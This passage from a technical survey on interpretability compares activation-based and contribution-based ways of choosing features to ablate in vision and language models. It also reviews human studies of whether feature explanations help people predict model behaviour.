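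The same comparison gave a more striking result in ViT-B, a vision transformer. For each layer, Melander and colleagues ran six trials with ten target classes, ten other classes and ten pictures from each class. They removed between 1% and 99% of the channels, starting with the most prominent ones in the chosen mode. In the main stream of information between blocks, removing channels chosen by contribution modes lowered accuracy on the target more than on other classes, especially in late layers. In the deeper half of the network, removing channels chosen by activation modes hurt the other classes more than the target.

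But activation modes in that stream correlated more strongly with the classes than contribution modes did. The features most closely associated with a class were therefore a worse guide to what predictions of that class depended on, apparently because some of those features suppress the class.

Removing channels inside the transformer's attention and processing layers had weaker effects. Because information can bypass those layers, removing a whole one lowered performance by only about 10%, which limits the effect of removing just some of its channels. Contribution modes still did better in the later layers, except at the end of the processing layers, where neither kind of mode had much effect.

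### What a fair comparison needs

Equal numbers of features are the easiest requirement to meet, and most of these experiments meet it. They differ more in the other controls:

| Experiment | Are the control features similarly active? | Does it test other classes? | Does it account for reconstruction error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | No | No | Not applicable |
| Hayne and colleagues | Only partly | No | Not applicable |
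| PatchSAE | Yes, for the dataset-wide latents | No | Yes |
| Audio network | No | Yes, all of them | Not applicable |
| Aircraft | No | No | Yes |
| CODEC | Probably | Yes, one random class per target | Not applicable, since it removes channels |

The size of a removal depends on the features' activations as well as their number. If five frequent channels each have an activation of 4, setting them to zero moves the layer's activations by a distance of $\sqrt{5 \times 4^2}$, or about 8.9. If only one of five random channels is active at 4, the distance is 4. A matched control would use channels with similar activations on the test pictures, or scale a random change to the same length. Either control should be added to a comparison that removes equal numbers of features, not replace it. If removing features chosen by contribution does more damage with a smaller change, that is stronger evidence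 for the method than more damage with a change of equal size.

The other classes should include the closest rivals as well as random ones, because removing one class's features can also affect similar classes. Yamamoto et al. (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, used gradients to choose less than 1% of a language model's neurons. Suppressing these neurons lowered scores on tests of cultural knowledge by up to 30% but had little effect on general language tests. However, neurons specific to one culture also supported knowledge of related cultures, which a general test would not detect.

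The choice between zero and mean ablation affects frequency and contribution differently. At the final layer, if $w$ is the difference between a feature's weights for the class and its rival, the two kinds of removal lower the margin by

$$w\,h \quad \text{(set to zero)}, \qquad w\,(h - \bar{h}) \quad \text{(set to the mean)}$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\bar{h}$ its mean over all pictures. Suppose a wheel feature has an activation of 3 in an ambulance picture, a mean of 3 and a weight difference of 1 relative to "boat". Setting it to zero lowers the margin by 3, and setting it to the mean changes nothing. A hull feature with an activation of 0, a mean of 1 and a weight difference of −2 does the opposite. Setting it to zero changes nothing, and setting it to the mean lowers the margin by 2.

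Zero ablation tends to favour features that are frequently active in the class, and it misses features that matter because they are absent. Mean ablation misses features with the same activation in every class, even if they separate the class from a particular rival class. An experiment should therefore report results from both methods.

For latents, the autoencoder's error needs its own treatment. If $S$ is the set of latents to remove, $z_j$ the activation of latent $j$, and $d_j$ its direction in the decoder, adding the reconstruction error back gives

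$$x' = \hat{x} - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j + (x - \hat{x}) = x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

The rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ cancel, which leaves the original activations minus the chosen latents. This is the cleanest way to test a removal, but it is less suitable for testing whether a few latents are enough by themselves, because the error may contain information about the class. For that test, a better baseline is the accuracy with all latents kept and no error added, such as PatchSAE's 64.82%.

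Researchers should also choose the features on one set of pictures and test them on another. Melander and colleagues found their modes using ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and drew the test pictures for ResNet-50 from the same set. This doesn't obviously favour contributions over activations, since both methods used the same pictures, but it could make both look more effective than they would be on new pictures.

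None of these experiments ranked the same features both by class frequency and by average contribution to a margin, then removed equal numbers from each list. CODEC comes closest, but an activation mode is a pattern of channels that are active together, not a ranking by class frequency. The comparison would be most informative for features on only one list, like the wheels and the roof rack in the ambulance example, because removing features on both lists can't show which ranking is better.

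## Tests in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It can act as a classifier either through a probe fitted on its activations or through the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

Researchers have come close to making the comparison in language models that is missing for image classifiers. They ranked latents by association and by estimated effect, then removed the same number from each list. They have also trained classifiers on data in which two properties predict the label equally well, so that no one can tell from association which one the classifier uses.

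### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

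The classifier was a linear layer on top of a small language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues then applied a method they call SHIFT:

1. Estimate how much each sparse autoencoder latent affects the classifier's loss on the training biographies. The estimate uses Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, summed over the positions in a text and averaged over texts.
2. Keep the latents whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. This left 67 latents in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
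3. Judge whether each of these latents is relevant to the profession, by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant. Some of these promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.
4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
5. If necessary, retrain the linear layer on the same biased biographies, with those latents still at zero.

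The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
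| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

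The original classifiers relied mostly on gender. SHIFT with retraining made them perform as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, without using any labels that separate gender from profession. Retraining on the biased biographies didn't bring the bias back, presumably because the remaining activations contained little usable information about gender.

Removing random latents is a weak control for the same reason as in image models, since most of them are probably inactive in any given text. The two rows that use balanced labels are more informative. In these, Marks and colleagues removed the 55 or 43 latents, or the same number of neurons, with the largest effect on predicting gender. SHIFT did about as well as removing the latents chosen this way, but removing neurons helped much less in Pythia and made Gemma slightly worse. According to Marks and colleagues, this is because the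 neurons that matter most for gender also matter for profession. They also tried SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

The concept bottleneck, which classifies a text by how similar its activations are to vectors for a set of concepts, beat SHIFT on Gemma until the linear layer was retrained. In Gemma, removing 43 latents also damaged information about the profession.

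In the training data, a latent for female-associated words could be active in nurses' biographies as often as a latent for nursing, so class frequency could not have separated the two. Estimated effect couldn't separate them either, because most of the latents with large effects were the ones that needed to be removed. Marks and colleagues needed the estimates to find the latents the classifier used, and the activating texts and promoted tokens to work out what those latents represent. They made these judgements themselves, knowing that gender was the confound, so the test doesn't show whether an auditor would spot an unexpected bias.

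The same paper also measured how concentrated effects are in a different task, choosing the verb form that agrees with a subject. Removing a few of the most important latents eliminated the models' ability to do this. Eliminating it by removing neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

### Two text properties that always occur together

A forum experiment from 2026 used a much stronger form of this confounding. In its simplest version, the language model Qwen3-1.7B learned to separate Spanish code from English prose and was then tested on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these texts by language, although sorting them by whether they were code or prose would have fitted the training data equally well.

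The experiment compared 37 properties of texts, such as hedging, capital letters and lying, in 663 pairs. These are properties of the input rather than internal features, but the comparisons show which of two equally predictive signals a classifier ends up using. Each property could be given a single strength score, like a chess rating. Scores calculated without a given pair predicted which of its two properties the classifier would use 92% of the time for a fully retrained model and 97% of the time for a probe on activations averaged over the text.

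For such a probe, the winner is mostly the property that changes the activations more. Suppose property A shifts the average activation by a vector $a$, property B shifts it by $b$, and the two shifts add. One training class has both properties and the other has neither, so the class means differ by $a + b$, and a simple probe's weights point in that direction. A text with A but not B lies $(a - b)/2$ from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

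$$(a + b)\cdot\frac{a - b}{2} = \frac{|a|^2 - |b|^2}{2}$$

If the shifts have lengths 3 and 2, the score is 2.5 and the probe follows A. In this special case, the size of an activation difference predicts what the classifier uses. The relationship was weaker for fully retrained models, where the rank correlation between strength and the size of the shift was 0.63.

Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest properties, so a lie detector trained on lies that also differ in tone from the truthful texts might learn the tone. Naming the intended property in the prompt usually moved a fully retrained model towards it but hardly affected probes. AI agents wrote most of the code for this experiment and nobody reviewed it in detail, so the exact figures are provisional.

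### Predicted and actual effects in four models

Guo and colleagues, who proved that observed activations do not in general determine the effect of an intervention, also measured how large the gap is in practice. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one sparse autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks were:

- **Factual recall:** country capitals (as free answers and as multiple choice), country languages, birthplaces and occupations.
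- **Words:** antonyms and the last letter of a word.
- **Patterns in the prompt:** continuing a series of examples, and naming the person who receives something in a sentence.
- **Arithmetic:** addition and two-digit subtraction.

The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. They compared prompts only when the task, answer and length were the same, because otherwise a probe would mostly have picked up differences between answers and lengths.

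They selected latents with FDFI, a statistical measure of importance that accounts for dependence between features but uses only activations and outputs. For each selected latent, they compared the coefficient of a linear probe with a gradient estimate of the effect of steering, which here means adding a small amount of the latent's direction at the last token. The median ratio of the gradient estimate to the probe coefficient was only 2.8% to 4.6%, depending on the model.

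Noisy probe coefficients could produce a gap like this, because chance makes some of them far too large. Guo and colleagues simulated the effect of noise on coefficients whose true values equalled the gradient estimates. This gave medians of about 7% to 23%, and none of the 20,000 simulations gave a median as low as the observed one.

Actual steering confirmed that the probes were wrong. For 380 combinations of a latent and a task, chosen for their large probe coefficients, the gradient estimate always had the right sign and was always closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was. The median probe coefficient was about 130 to 400 times too large. This was an easy test for the gradient, though, because a gradient is accurate by definition for small enough changes, and the median change in the answer's probability was less than 0.1%.

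Removing a latent is a harder test because it takes away the latent's whole activation. Guo and colleagues set each selected latent to zero at every token except the first and kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with the actual effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
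| Correlation with the actual effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probes' sign scores are worse than chance, largely because a prediction of no change counted as a wrong sign. The probes used only the activation at the last token, so they predicted no change whenever a latent was inactive there. This happened often because many latents are active only earlier in the prompt.

Guo and colleagues also tried a fairer probe, which uses activations averaged over the whole prompt. This nearly eliminated the predictions of no change, but the gradient estimates were still only 6% to 30% as large as the new probe's predictions and had the opposite sign in 16% to 54% of cases. The original probe's position therefore explains much of its poor sign score, but not the whole gap.

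### The "Turkish" example

Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Guo and colleagues compared the latents it ranked first and 23rd.

| Latent set to zero | FDFI rank | Size of the change to the activations | Gradient estimate | Actual effect | Probability of "Turkish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102779 | 1 | 97.0 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 35.3% |
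| 99439 | 23 | 24.2 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 40.3% |

Removing the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as removing the other latent did, but it hardly changed the answer. The other latent had counted against the correct answer, much as the roof rack did in the ambulance example. The gradient estimate of its effect was accurate to within about 12%.

The example is an illustration rather than evidence, because Guo and colleagues picked it after seeing the overall results. Their rule accepted only cases in which latents chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by FDFI, and this was the only case that qualified.

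### Where the gradient estimate breaks down

Gradient estimates become less reliable as the intervention grows. Guo and colleagues repeated the steering with steps as large as a latent's highest activation on the evaluation prompts. The gradient estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the latents that FDFI had selected. At five times that step, the share was 65% to 74%. The probe coefficient was still less accurate than the gradient estimate in at least 95% of cases.

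Its ability to find the most influential latent declined sooner. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked how often each measure ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first.

| Ranking | Step of one standard deviation | Highest activation | Five times the highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |

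Random choice would succeed about 3.3 times out of 28, so the gradient was little better than chance at the largest step. Practitioners who steer models with large steps therefore need to run the intervention rather than estimate its effect from the gradient.

### Equal numbers of latents, chosen by six rules

The last experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to the test that image studies lack. For each of 28 combinations of a model and a task, they used six rules to choose latents, with the same number (at most ten) for each rule. They then set each rule's latents to zero on prompts that had not been used for the gradient rule, and measured the size of the average change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

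| Rule compared with the gradient | Combinations in which the gradient's latents had the larger effect | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 28 of 28 | 1.06 |
| Correlation with the output | 28 of 28 | 0.95 |
| Rank test | 28 of 28 | 0.93 |
| Difference between class means | 24 of 28 | 0.72 |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 | 0.49 |

The difference between class means is closely related to class frequency, though none of these rules is class frequency itself. The two "classes" are the prompts with log-probabilities in the top third and those in the bottom third.

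On Gemma-2-2B, the latents chosen by FDFI had a larger average effect than those chosen by the gradient. Across all models, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods included zero, running from −0.18 to 1.44, when Guo and colleagues allowed for the choice of tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the gradient is better than FDFI. A correlational method that accounts for dependence between latents can apparently find influential groups, even though it picked the wrong individual latent in the Turkish example.

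The comparison also favours the gradient rule because that rule selected for the largest combined effect, and so for latents that push the answer in the same direction. The other rules ranked latents by the size of their correlation or probe coefficient, ignoring its sign, so they could mix latents whose effects partly cancel, as may have happened with CODEC's activation modes. Choosing latents with the same sign under every rule would show how much of the gradient's advantage comes from this difference.

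### Latents that track the input and latents that drive the output

Research on steering has reached a similar conclusion. Guo and colleagues cite *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) among the papers finding that evidence from a latent's activations rarely coincides with evidence from its effect on the output. Many latents either activate whenever a certain pattern appears in the input or make certain output tokens more likely, but not both.

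A sparse autoencoder's weights help explain why. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a latent's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder weights determine what it adds to the model's activations. They compared the encoder weights with the vectors that represent incoming tokens, and the decoder weights with the weights that produce the logits. For each comparison, they counted the latents whose ten best-matching tokens form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold".

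In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent groups on the input side were common in the first layers and became negligible after the first third of the model. On the output side, they were almost absent at first, but more than half of the latents had them in the last layer. A label based on the texts that activate an early latent may therefore be accurate but reveal little about which answers the latent supports. In the Gemma-2 models, which use the same vectors for incoming tokens and for logits, both counts were high in the first and last layers and lower in between.

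Liu and Deng then set latents with coherent output tokens to zero, 100 per layer, in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. As a control, they paired each with a latent that lacked coherent output tokens but was active at the same position and changed the activations by a similar amount. The chosen latents had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Their median effect on the matching token's logit was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

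This is the size-matched control that most of the image experiments lack, so the difference can't come from larger changes to the activations. The result is less surprising than it looks, because Liu and Deng chose latents whose weights point towards a token's logit, then measured that logit on the text that activated each latent most. It confirms that decoder weights are a good guide to a latent's direct effect on a token, but it doesn't measure how much the latent contributes to typical predictions.

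### Information gain against ablation

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared an associational ranking with a causal one for individual neurons instead of latents. Their prompts contained a website's name and its IP address, and the model had to copy one of the two. They first searched five language models for the attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) that did this copying, and found between one and nine per model. In this study, a "neuron" is one number in a head's output.

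The causal ranking measures how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls when a neuron is set to zero. The associational one uses information gain, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether a prompt is one of these copying tasks or an ordinary arithmetic question. The activation is sorted into eight bins $b$, and with $H$ for entropy and $Y$ for the type of prompt,

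$$\mathrm{IG} = H(Y) - \sum_b P(b)\,H(Y \mid b)$$

When the two types are equally common, a neuron has an information gain of 1 bit if its bins separate them perfectly and 0 bits if it is unrelated to the type.

The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three models, the top neurons differed but were in the same head, and in one they were in different heads. Agreement on the head is uninformative for Qwen3-8B because only one head was left.

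Qwen3-8B also has a neuron that the model uses but that is a weak indicator of prompt type. The neuron with the largest ablation effect detected copying prompts with an AUC of 0.665, where AUC is the probability that a random copying prompt scores higher than a random non-copying prompt. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, random neurons in the same head averaged 0.63, and the whole head reached 1.

Comparing only the top neurons exaggerates the disagreement, because two nearly identical rankings can have different top neurons if several are almost tied. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, which would make ties likely. A correlation between the complete rankings would be a better measure. Kadir and colleagues also ran each model only once.

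### Removing one latent changes which others are selected

All these experiments judge other measures against the effect of removing a latent. This standard has problems for sparse autoencoders. One concerns TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a TopK autoencoder keeps three latents and the four highest scores are 5, 3, 2.1 and 2.0. If removing a latent in an earlier layer lowers the third score by only 0.2, the third latent's activation drops from 2.1 to zero and the fourth's jumps from zero to 2.0.

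Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of autoencoders on adjacent layers of small Pythia models. Removing one latent changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the total squared change in that layer's latent values. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, whose latents don't compete for selection, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5%.

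Attribution graphs, which use gradients to map how latents affect one another, usually keep the set of selected latents fixed. Li corrected for this by adding the predicted changes to all scores and selecting the top latents again. In one Pythia pair, this reduced the median relative error in predicting the next layer's latents from 0.739 to 0.121.

The correction didn't improve predictions of the model's output. When Li inserted the corrected activations into the model on the task of choosing the correct verb form, their average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the uncorrected ones and 0.237 for predicting no change. The newly selected latents accounted for only 8% of the true effect. Li also decoded the latents that switched on or off back into the layer's activations. The median size of the resulting change was 1.25 to 1.72 times that of the model's own, depending on the pair.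 Inside the model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's output test held that error fixed.

Li tested the output on one task and one pair of autoencoders. If the result holds more widely, a researcher who removes a latent and lists the later latents that switch on or off will overstate the effects of removing it. Measuring the change in the model's output is safer.

### Latents with inflated ablation effects

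Ranking latents by the change in the output can also mislead. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few tokens and in a few dimensions. These can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer's activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that autoencoders often reconstruct this direction from several latents that each point partly in other directions.

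For example, an autoencoder can rebuild the activation (10, 0) as (5, 5) + (5, −5). The second coordinates cancel as long as both latents are present. Removing the first latent leaves (5, −5), so the second coordinate is −5 when it should be 0. The model may then perform much worse, even if the removed latent represents nothing that the model uses. Adding back the autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't help, because the removal still subtracts (5, 5) from the original activation.

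Across ten models, latents of this kind made up about 1% of those in use, but their share of the total ablation effect was 2 to 66 times as large. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent that points away from the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, as expected if the damage comes from the broken cancellation.

The latents that rebuild the dominant direction vary with the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. In the five most affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no close match when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. A list of a model's "most important" latents may therefore reflect one training run of the autoencoder more than the model itself.

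To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction from the activations before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred in other runs. Ranking only the latents that don't point along the dominant direction worked about as well and required no retraining.

Delisle and Tan cite SHIFT's paper as one that selects latents by ablation effect, but SHIFT was probably not affected much. Its autoencoders for Pythia were trained with a penalty on the total size of the activations, and autoencoders of that type had highly reproducible top latents in all eight models Delisle and Tan tested. SHIFT also used Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models with the weakest dominant direction. Guo and colleagues were partly protected too, because they never changed the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding that token reduces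 the dominant direction's share of the variation from 97% to 3%.

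## Studies of whether people can use the explanations

Ablation can test whether a list of features describes the network accurately, but not whether an auditor learns anything from reading it. Researchers have studied the second question by showing explanations to people. The results are hard to compare because some studies asked people whether an explanation made sense and others asked them to make predictions.

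### Plausible, useful for prediction, and true of the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. The paper warns against treating these as the same property, since an explanation can have either without the other. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

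*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured whether an explanation helps a person predict a model's answers on new pictures. Someone who has learned the model's rules should be able to do this, but merely liking the explanation doesn't help.

In the invented ambulance classifier, a feature can be active, and more common in ambulances than in vans, without contributing to the answer "ambulance". "It has wheels and a red stripe, and it is on a street" is a plausible reason for that answer, but only the stripe supports it over "van". The street feature is active for 70% of ambulances and 40% of vans. If half the pictures show ambulances, half show vans, and the classifier labels them all correctly, a person who learns only that streets are associated with the answer "ambulance" can guess "ambulance" whenever there is a street and "van" otherwise. These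 guesses match the classifier's answers for (70% + 60%) / 2 = 65% of pictures, even though both of the street's weights are zero.

Successful prediction is therefore evidence that an explanation identifies something correlated with the output, but the model may not use it. An explanation can also be true of the model without letting anyone predict its answers, as with a complete list of a network's weights.

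Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, so conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Contributions at a linear final layer are an exception because they can be calculated exactly.

### 12,800 judgements without a control

Kuwajima and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge their lists of features, which contain up to three features that are active in the picture and frequent for the predicted class. They used 32 ImageNet classes, because people would struggle to tell 1,000 apart, with ten pictures per class. Twenty workers answered each of two questions about every picture, which makes 12,800 judgements:

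- **Agreement with the picture:** are the features relevant to the whole picture or to parts of it? Workers did not see the predicted label.
- **Agreement with the label:** if an object has these features, does it belong to the predicted class? Workers did not see the picture.

Workers chose one of four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and Kuwajima and colleagues grouped these into agree or disagree. On average, 75% agreed that the features fitted the picture and 70% that they fitted the label.

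When the network's prediction was correct, agreement on both questions tended to be high. When it was wrong, agreement ranged from low to high, although the most common result was above 80% on both. Kuwajima and colleagues conclude that their method analyses correct predictions better. But a true explanation of a mistake may well look odd. For example, if a network calls a husky a wolf because of the snow behind it, "snow" is the right explanation, but a worker asked whether an object with snow is a wolf should disagree.

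Kuwajima and colleagues did not include a control in which workers saw random features or those of a different picture or class. They used random maps only in their deletion test. We therefore don't know how much agreement comes from the wording alone, and descriptions joined by "or" fit many pictures. If workers had also agreed with 60% of shuffled lists, only 15 of the 75 percentage points would reflect a match between the features and the picture. The label question needs a control even more, because the method looks up its features by the predicted class.

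A control of this kind can change the conclusion. In an experiment from *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was. Some read a written explanation of the case, and others read one for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, differences well within chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right explanation and to 3.90 with the wrong one. If the experiment had measured only confidence, both kinds of explanation would have looked helpful.

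Recent studies still use ratings. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) asks volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 whether the explanation and the prediction have a clear causal relationship. The volunteers see a picture, a label and three phrases, so they can judge only whether such a relationship is plausible. One phrase for a foxglove describes its use in medicinal teas and tinctures, which a photograph can't show.

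For *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers looked at the ten pictures that most activate a concept and rated whether they could find a meaning in it. For concepts with low ratings, the ratings rose when maps of the responsible pixels were added, especially in early layers. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since ratings chosen for being low tend to be higher the next time. Like the 2019 judgements, these ratings measure how much sense an explanation makes to people, so they can't show whether the named features contributed to the prediction.

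### Does low agreement locate the fault?

Kuwajima and colleagues also propose using the two scores to repair a network by adding layers to the part at fault. Low agreement with the picture would suggest that the layers up to conv5, which extract the features, have not learned enough visual attributes. Low agreement with the label would suggest a fault in the later layers, which make the decision.

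This works only if the written descriptions fit the maps, the listed maps are the ones the network used, and people would recognise the network's reasons as good ones. Several of the paper's own examples break these conditions. In all of them the network's answer was correct:

| Predicted class | What workers thought | What the scores would imply | A better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | The features fit the picture but not the label | Faulty decision layers | The maps may respond to round speakers, but their descriptions are "rubber tires" and "rounded" |
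| Baseball | The features fit the picture but not the label | Faulty decision layers | The network gave the right answer a probability of 1.0, for reasons that people don't recognise |
| Barber chair | The features fit neither | Faults in both parts | The network was confident and correct, and the descriptions or the choice of maps may be wrong |

Kuwajima and colleagues treat the cassette player as a labelling problem and the barber chair as a sign that some of a network's workings can't be made transparent. Both readings are reasonable, but they give a developer no way to tell whether the description or the network is poor. The paper acknowledges that agreement with the picture may also have been low in some cases because the list was short.

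If the proposal is right, retraining only the layers after conv5 should improve accuracy most for pictures with low label agreement. Kuwajima and colleagues do not report testing this, so the scores are at best a reason to look at a picture again.

### Predicting what activates a feature

A prediction task is harder to pass on impressions alone because it has right and wrong answers. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested feature visualisation, a popular way of explaining single units. A feature visualisation is an artificial picture that an algorithm adjusts until it activates a unit very strongly. Supporters of the method believed that these pictures isolate the cause of the activation, whereas photographs also contain things that merely occur alongside it.

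The participants, 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers, saw nine reference pictures for a unit of InceptionV1. They then saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the unit, each with a square covering a different part of it. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

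| Reference pictures | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Reference pictures of any kind raised crowd workers' accuracy by six or seven percentage points, and the artificial pictures helped no more than photographs did. A participant who knew nothing about the unit could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered. Most of the participants' success could therefore have come from general knowledge of photographs.

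Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a similar problem in another task. Participants see pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures activates it more. The researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which contain little information about it. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the wrong answer. In an earlier study, the scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer, but subtracting the scores from the altered task as baselines puts the vision transformer ahead.

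Their own study, with 377 participants after quality checks, covered sparse autoencoder latents from six vision transformers. For each of 559 pictures, the researchers took the three latents that contributed most to the prediction, measuring contribution as activation times gradient. Participants studied examples of where a latent was active. Then, instead of choosing between two pictures, some clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the latent to be active, and others described the latent in words. A click scores 50 on a spot with average activation and 100 on the strongest spot.

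Median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to 86 for a network of similar size trained on labelled pictures. Participants felt most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, although these descriptions agreed least with one another. Latents that were active in a small area were easier to understand than those spread over the picture. The click scores rely on an estimated map of where each latent was active, but a second estimation method gave broadly the same ranking of networks.

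Chiaburu and colleagues ran a much smaller survey, in which 16 people studied two latents and predicted their activations in new pictures. Their predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.51 for a latent that seemed to represent branches and 0.63 for one that seemed to represent water. A language model that read only captions did better, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88.

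All three studies measured whether people understand when or where a feature is active. In the ambulance example, a participant could correctly identify when and where the street feature is active without knowing that the classifier does not use it. The latents in the 2026 study had large contributions only because the researchers selected them for that property.

### Predicting the model's answer

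The 2021 study by Colin and colleagues asked participants to predict the classifier itself. Participants studied pictures together with the model's answers, and most groups also saw an explanation of each answer. They then predicted the model's answers for new pictures without explanations, since an explanation that gave away the label would otherwise get a perfect score. For a group trained on $K$ pictures, the utility of an explanation method is

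$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of participants who saw explanations}}{\text{accuracy of participants who did not}}$$

The researchers average this over several training sessions. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. Another control group saw maps of eye-catching regions, calculated without the model. This tests whether any extra picture would help, for example by making participants pay more attention.

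Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods in three situations with 1,150 participants. In one, a classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. Half of its answers in the study were wrong, so participants could not succeed by naming the animal. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 in this situation, compared with 0.95 for the uninformative maps. In another, a classifier confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped participants significantly more than having no explanation.

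They also scored each heatmap method for faithfulness by deleting the pixels it marked as important and measuring the drop in the model's output. Methods with better faithfulness scores were not more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. A heatmap can mark the right place without showing what matters there, such as whether it is the shape of an ear or its colour.

### What VisionLogic's participants saw

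Geng and colleagues used the same design to test VisionLogic, which selects features by their contributions to the predicted class. Participants saw boxes marking the parts of a picture that each selected feature depends on. For a feature with a positive activation, the method finds the boxes as follows:

1. Use Grad-CAM to make a heatmap for the feature's activation, rather than for the class.
2. Draw boxes around the areas where the heatmap reaches at least 60% of its maximum.
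3. Blur the picture inside the boxes and calculate the activation again.
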